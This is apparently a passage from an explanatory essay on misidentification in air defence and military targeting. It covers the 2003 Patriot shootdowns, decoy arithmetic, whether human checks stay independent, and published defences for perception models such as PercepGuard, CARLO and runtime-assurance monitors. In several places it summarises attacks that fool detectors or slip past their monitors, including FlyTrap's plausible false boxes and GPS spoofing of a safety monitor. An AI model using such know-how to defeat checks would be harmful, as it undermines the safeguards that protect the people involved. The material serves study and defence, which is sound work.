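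Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a more specific account from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. They said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook three American jets for the enemy and fired three missiles, one at each. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert because of the drone attack and classed the F-15Es as hostile when they appeared on radar. Central Command announced an investigation, but no public findings explain what the pilot saw or what part software played. If the account is right, one mistaken belief led to the loss of three aircraft, because a person who has misidentified the first jet in a formation will probably misidentify the others.

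### Seconds per target

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. If the crew wants to stop it at least 10 kilometres from the ship, the time for a decision is

t = (D − d) / v − d / u − s

- t is the time left for a person to decide.
- D is the distance at which the radar first detects the missile, here 28 kilometres.
- d is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, here 10 kilometres.
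- v is the speed of the attacking missile.
- u is the average speed of the interceptor, here 1 kilometre per second.
- s is the time that the system needs to form a reliable track, here 10 seconds.

| Attacker | Speed | Time left to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 340 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 40 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | None |

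In forty seconds, a crew member can look at the screen and ask a colleague a short question, but can hardly call an aircraft by radio, wait for an answer and compare it with the flight plan. Crews can gain time by letting the missile come closer or by using radar aircraft to detect it earlier. But more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

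People have plenty of time to check a single drone, but not a hundred arriving together. Four people sharing the work would have less than 14 seconds for each drone. If a careful check takes two minutes, they can finish about 11 before time runs out.

Analysts who look for targets on land have more time, but decoys can use it up. Suppose six analysts take five minutes over each report, so the team can check 72 an hour. The software finds 60 real vehicles an hour, which the team can handle. The enemy then puts out 100 decoys, and the software reports all of them on each hourly pass. The team now receives 160 reports an hour and falls 88 further behind every hour. To keep up, it would have to cut each check to two and a quarter minutes or find eight more analysts. A simple copy of a howitzer costs under $1,000, so the decoys might cost the enemy $100,000. They don't have to fool the analysts,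 because rejecting a decoy takes as long as confirming a real vehicle.

The team can partly counter the decoys. Once an analyst has rejected one, the software can ignore it until it moves, so the enemy has to keep moving its decoys. The team can also stop checking reports once it has found enough targets. If the army has twenty missiles to fire, the analysts need to check about 53 reports to find twenty real vehicles, which takes 44 minutes instead of the 17 it would take without decoys. The delay matters if the vehicles move every half hour, but much less if they stay put all day.

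Armies also decide how much checking is enough. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom the Lavender system had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military disputed the report. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

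### When a second opinion is independent

How much a human check adds depends on how often the person would confirm a report even if it were wrong. Suppose half of the software's reports are right, and an analyst who looks at the raw picture confirms 90 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the false ones. Then 90 percent of the reports the analyst confirms are real.

Now suppose that a busier analyst accepts half of the reports without really looking and judges the rest just as well. This analyst confirms 95 percent of the real targets but also 55 percent of the false ones:

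0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 0.63

Only 63 percent of the confirmed reports are real, not much better than the 50 percent before anyone checked. The paperwork is the same in both cases, so a commander who sees that a human confirmed the target can't tell which kind of check it was.

The simplest way to keep the check independent is to have analysts write down what they see before the software shows its label. They can do this when the target will still be there in an hour, such as a bridge, a parked aircraft or a missile battery that is staying put. They can also search a random sample of the pictures in which the software found nothing. Both methods give up some of the speed for which the army bought the software. Slipping known false reports into the queue would at least measure how often analysts approve reports without checking them.

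Sometimes the best check is to consult another source rather than look at the picture again. Another person on the Gettysburg, looking at the same faulty display, would probably have seen the same "unknown" aircraft. Calling the carrier to ask whether all its jets had landed would have added information missing from the display. An opponent that can paint a truck to fool a camera usually has no influence over a fuel record or a flight schedule, though it may be able to jam the radio or feed false reports to an informant.

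A good decoy can fool even an independent analyst, as decoys fooled the pilots over Kosovo. But the analyst rules out the cheaper attacks, which fool a network but not a person, so the enemy has to build something that also looks right to the human eye. Wood and plastic sheeting can be enough when the observer is several kilometres away.

A supersonic missile arrives too fast for people to check the system's output. They can only exercise judgment beforehand, when they decide which speeds, heights and directions the system may treat as hostile and when it may fire without human approval.

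## Can rules and physics checks protect a model that has been fooled?

Engineers can use written rules to replace a learned detector, check its output, or limit what a weapon may do regardless of that output. These rules don't depend on training data, so they contain no quirks from training that an attacker could exploit.

Replacing a learned model with rules works best when a few measurements are enough to identify an object. Speed and height, for example, can usually distinguish a ballistic missile from an airliner. But nobody has written rules that tell a truck from a tractor in a photograph as reliably as a learned model does, so engineers mostly rely on checks and limits for camera images.

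### A parked truck at 200 km/h

Suppose a detector labels an object a parked truck, while a tracking program calculates its speed as 200 kilometres an hour. At least one of these results is wrong, but it takes time to measure the speed reliably enough to confirm the conflict. If each measured position is uncertain by a metre, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart may be off by about 50 kilometres an hour. Positions a second apart reduce the error to about 5 kilometres an hour. The conflict also doesn't show which result is wrong, because the tracker may have switched from following one vehicle to another.

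*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents a check called PercepGuard, which is built on this idea. Detection systems usually classify objects separately from tracking their motion, so a patch that changes the label may not change the track. PercepGuard follows the box around an object from frame to frame, estimates which kind of object moves that way, and raises an alarm if the label doesn't match. It detected 96 percent of attacks on average when the researchers displayed or projected patches in front of a real camera.

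Other researchers got weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which presents a rival defence, tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector mistake cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard scored 0.781, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that leaves the label alone and shifts the boxes slightly, so that a self-driving car predicts the wrong path for another vehicle. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, presumably because a car that seems to drift a little still moves like a car.

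The worst result comes from an attack designed to get past the check. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks camera systems that follow a chosen target, and it makes the false boxes move plausibly. PercepGuard raised the alarm in 2.8 percent of cases. The PercepGuard paper had reported catching 99 percent of attacks, with false alarms on 5 percent of unaltered scenes. FlyTrap therefore set off alarms less often than unaltered scenes had in those earlier tests.

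Paint can even make a parked vehicle appear to move. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that a model misreads slightly differently from each angle. As a self-driving car approaches, the painted object seems to move, and the car brakes unnecessarily. The apparent motion is smooth, so a check for sudden jumps would not detect it.

PercepGuard judges movement with a second neural network, so it isn't really a written rule. *AD$^2$* (2026), a newer check that compares overlapping cameras and successive moments, is also a learned classifier. If the detector and the check use the same images, an attacker who knows both can compute a single pattern designed to fool both.

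### A car that casts no shadow

A check is harder to defeat if the attacker needs better equipment to pass it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who added little more than 60 false laser points could make three different lidar models report a nonexistent car five to eight metres away in over 80 percent of attempts. A real car at that distance should return about 2,000 points. The models accepted so few because a real car that is mostly hidden behind another may return no more than that, and they hadn't learned that a car with nothing in front of it should return many more.

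Retraining on data that included false cars helped only a little. It cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83.6 to 70.1 percent, but it also made that model much worse at finding real cars that were partly hidden.

Their alternative, CARLO, applies the missing rule directly. A real car stops most of the laser pulses that reach it, so the lidar records little from the space behind. CARLO takes all the points in the direction of a reported car and calculates

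g = N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

where N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of points in front of the car's box, inside it and behind it. Suppose 2,000 pulses return from that direction. If a real car stops 1,900 of them and 100 pass through its windows, g is 5 percent. If an attacker has replaced only 60 with false points and the rest come from a wall further away, g is 97 percent.

When the result is unclear, CARLO divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and counts the cubes that laser pulses have passed through, since pulses can't pass through solid metal. This takes about a tenth of a second per vehicle, but it is needed so rarely that the average time per vehicle is 8.5 milliseconds.

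CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from around 80 percent to 5.5 percent. It hardly ever rejected real cars, and those it did reject were at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also tried to defeat their own check by shrinking the false car's box so that it would contain less empty space. They failed, but their method could only adjust the false points as a group, which barely changed the size of the box. A better attack may exist.

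The test also limited the attacker to 200 false points, the most that the researchers' equipment could produce reliably. An attacker with a better laser might fill in more of the false car. An attacker could also get round the rule by putting the false car directly behind a real one, where, under CARLO's rule, a car should have few points and no visible empty space. Hallyburton and colleagues used this kind of position, placing false points on the line of sight to a real car.

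*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) adds a check on movement by comparing the objects detected in the lidar data with those predicted from earlier frames. The researchers report a 98 percent success rate in detecting false cars. A false car that moves smoothly from frame to frame, as Hallyburton and colleagues' did, would be a harder test.

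Engineers can also build the physics into a learned model. Sun and colleagues designed one that first processes the scene from the lidar's viewpoint, where gaps between the points are easy to see, and it cut the attack's success rate to 2.3 percent. Whether engineers write the rule or a network learns it, the protection comes from the attacker's difficulty in producing enough laser points in the right places. An attacker who uses a solid object doesn't face that difficulty, since a wooden rocket launcher stops laser pulses as well as a steel one.

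### Every stop sign is an octagon

Several weak checks can together overrule a detector. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) combines a main network that detects a road sign with simpler programs that detect its shape and contents. Written rules, such as "every stop sign is an octagon", connect their outputs. The system learns from examples how much weight to give each output.

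Suppose the main network reports a stop sign, and two other programs look for features that every stop sign has. If there is no other evidence, the probability that the sign is real is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w − m))

- w is the weight of the main network.
- m is the total weight of the required features that are missing.

With w = 2 and a weight of 1.5 for each feature, p is 88 percent if both features are present, 62 percent if one is missing and 27 percent if both are missing. The checks can therefore overrule the network only if both features are missing.

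Gürel and colleagues report that their system resisted a range of attacks better than adversarial training did, even when the attacker could see inside the models, and that its accuracy on unaltered signs stayed about the same. They also prove that the combination can outperform the main network alone, but the proof assumes that the programs err independently during an attack. That assumption fails if an attacker covers a speed-limit sign with an octagonal board.

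The method may also suit road signs better than military targets. Governments design road signs to be recognisable, while armies cover their vehicles with nets and change their outlines. A rule that every tank has a visible gun barrel would reject a real tank if camouflage hid its barrel.

In 2022 DARPA announced a broader programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), to combine learned models with explicit facts and logical rules. Even if its logic is sound, such a system can give a wrong answer when a fooled model supplies the facts.

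### Keeping an untrusted controller within limits

Engineers can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage. Sha (2001) called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", and engineers now usually call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. It works in five steps:

1. A complex controller, which nobody has proved safe, proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates whether the system could still reach a safe state after that action.
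3. If it could, the system carries out the action.
4. If it couldn't, a switch gives control to a much simpler fallback that engineers have verified.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the system is well within its limits.

Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

A drone that must not cross a boundary shows how the switching rule works. If the fallback simply brakes, the monitor has to switch to it when the distance to the boundary falls to

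d = v s + v² / (2a) + e

- v is the drone's speed towards the boundary, here 20 metres per second.
- s is the time it takes to switch, here half a second.
- a is how hard the drone can brake, here 5 metres per second squared.
- e is a margin for error in the drone's measured position, here 15 metres.

The result is 65 metres. The drone will stop before the boundary even if its camera has mistaken a bus for a tank. At 40 metres per second the distance rises to 195 metres, so a faster drone has to give up much more of its search area.

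The guarantee depends on the monitor's own measurements. If false satellite signals make the drone seem 100 metres further from the boundary than it is, the monitor switches when the drone is already 35 metres past the line, and the drone stops 85 metres past it, even though the brakes and switching logic have worked perfectly. A second navigation system that uses motion sensors can limit this error, though Shen and colleagues' attack on Apollo shows that combining it with satellite navigation isn't always enough.

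Some monitors don't have this problem. If an untrusted program sorts a list, a simple checker can confirm that the items are in order and none is missing. If the check fails, the system can use a slower sorter that engineers have proved correct. The checker needs only the list, but a monitor that has to confirm that an object is a tank needs information about the world. If it uses the same camera as the model, it may get the same false information.

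Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. A drone over a field can usually stop or turn back. A ship's crew facing what might be a supersonic missile has no such option, because holding fire is safe if the object is an airliner but may be fatal if it is a missile. A launched interceptor may also be hard to call back. Runtime assurance therefore fits movement and geographic limits much better than the decision to fire in self-defence.

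### Asking instead of looking

Armed forces can ask an object to identify itself, which avoids some of the problems of judging it by its appearance. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. In the encrypted version, the right reply depends on a secret key and on the challenge, which changes each time, so an enemy can't record one reply and reuse it later. If the reply has a million possible values, a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

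An enemy could still relay the challenge to a real friendly aircraft and send back its reply, but the detour would delay it. If the detour adds 30 kilometres to the signal's path, the reply arrives a tenth of a millisecond late and seems to come from an aircraft 15 kilometres beyond the one on the radar. A valid reply that arrives on time is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, regardless of how a camera or radar model has classified it.

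The absence of a reply says much less. A transponder can break or lose power, or its crew can leave it off because the reply lets passive sensors track the aircraft. If hostile objects never reply, the probability that a silent one is hostile is

P = h / ( h + (1 − h) q )

where h is the share of all objects that are hostile and q is the share of the others that fail to reply. With q at 1 percent, silence means a 99 percent chance of an enemy if half the objects are hostile. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one in a hundred of those flights had failed to reply, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so silence alone would have meant about a 2 percent chance of a missile.

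A missing reply to an encrypted identification query is even less informative when civilians are present. An airliner can't give an encrypted reply because its transponder has no military key, and anyone with the right equipment can imitate its civilian codes. Farm trucks and people on foot carry no transponder. Encrypted identification can protect a force from its own weapons, but it can't tell enemies from civilians among everyone else.

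### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is also a test of using written rules instead of a learned model. It sorted targets by criteria that engineers had programmed into its computer. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the criteria were based on speed, trajectory, altitude and the reply to an identification challenge.

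Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed its performance, says the system had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The Board judged that eight of the nine engagements with Iraqi missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. In the same war, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

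The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery as the Tornado began its descent. The crew sent an identification challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the aircraft instantly.

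The inquiry criticised the classification rules because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Investigators thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules also counted the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, although an aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

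The identification equipment failed separately. The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the flight. They thought a power fault was the most likely cause, and found that some power faults might not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted challenges but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if that part of the transponder still worked.

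The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had focused on general threats rather than false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

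The official accounts differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its procedures and had not been negligent. The British inquiry also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training and the planning of the aircraft's route. Its broader explanation is more convincing because a transponder failure is foreseeable, and the rest of the system should have allowed for it.

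*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy's 2013 master's thesis at MIT, examines the shootdown as the product of interactions between the parts of a system. What happened to one of the safeguards fits that view. A Patriot battery commander told FlightGlobal that crews may not fire at an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor, even if its transponder isn't working. But that rule doesn't protect an aircraft that the computer has classified as a missile.

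The second shootdown came on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the centre gave the order to fire two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

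The two batteries had separate radars, but they were the same kind of system, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Central Command's summary didn't explain why the batteries mistook a jet for a faster missile, so one can't divide the blame between the classification rules and the operators the way one can for the Tornado.

In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, nobody was hurt.

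The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as training exercises had already shown. It also criticised the weak links between air-defence systems and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and not having batteries work alone. The Army later improved the classification software and added satellite radios to battalion command posts.

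Patriot's written rules failed without any deception. Opponents have also exploited written rules, as when a jammer draws a radar's range gate away from the aircraft.

### What a narrower rule would cost

The British inquiry preferred narrower criteria, and one advantage of written criteria is that engineers can work out what they exclude by reading them. Suppose the computer had required a speed of at least 600 metres per second before classifying anything as an anti-radiation missile. As long as the radar measured speed correctly, a Tornado descending at 250 metres per second could not have met that requirement, whatever its transponder did.

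They can't read a learned classifier this way, so they have to test it on examples. If it made no mistakes on records of all 41,000 coalition sorties, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below about one in 14,000. That would still allow about three mistakes in another war of the same size, and the test would not measure how often the classifier fails on targets that someone has altered to fool it.

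The speed rule lets slower anti-radiation missiles through, and an enemy that learns the threshold can choose slower weapons. If the crew waits five seconds for a second measurement, a missile flying at 900 metres per second comes 4.5 kilometres closer.

The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, where a battery doesn't fire on aircraft. If the system enforces a corridor by position alone, a wrong classification can't override it, whereas it can override the protection for "unknown aircraft". But an enemy that discovers the corridor can fly through it. Commanders can keep moving it, but then every returning crew has to know the latest route, including a crew whose radio has failed.
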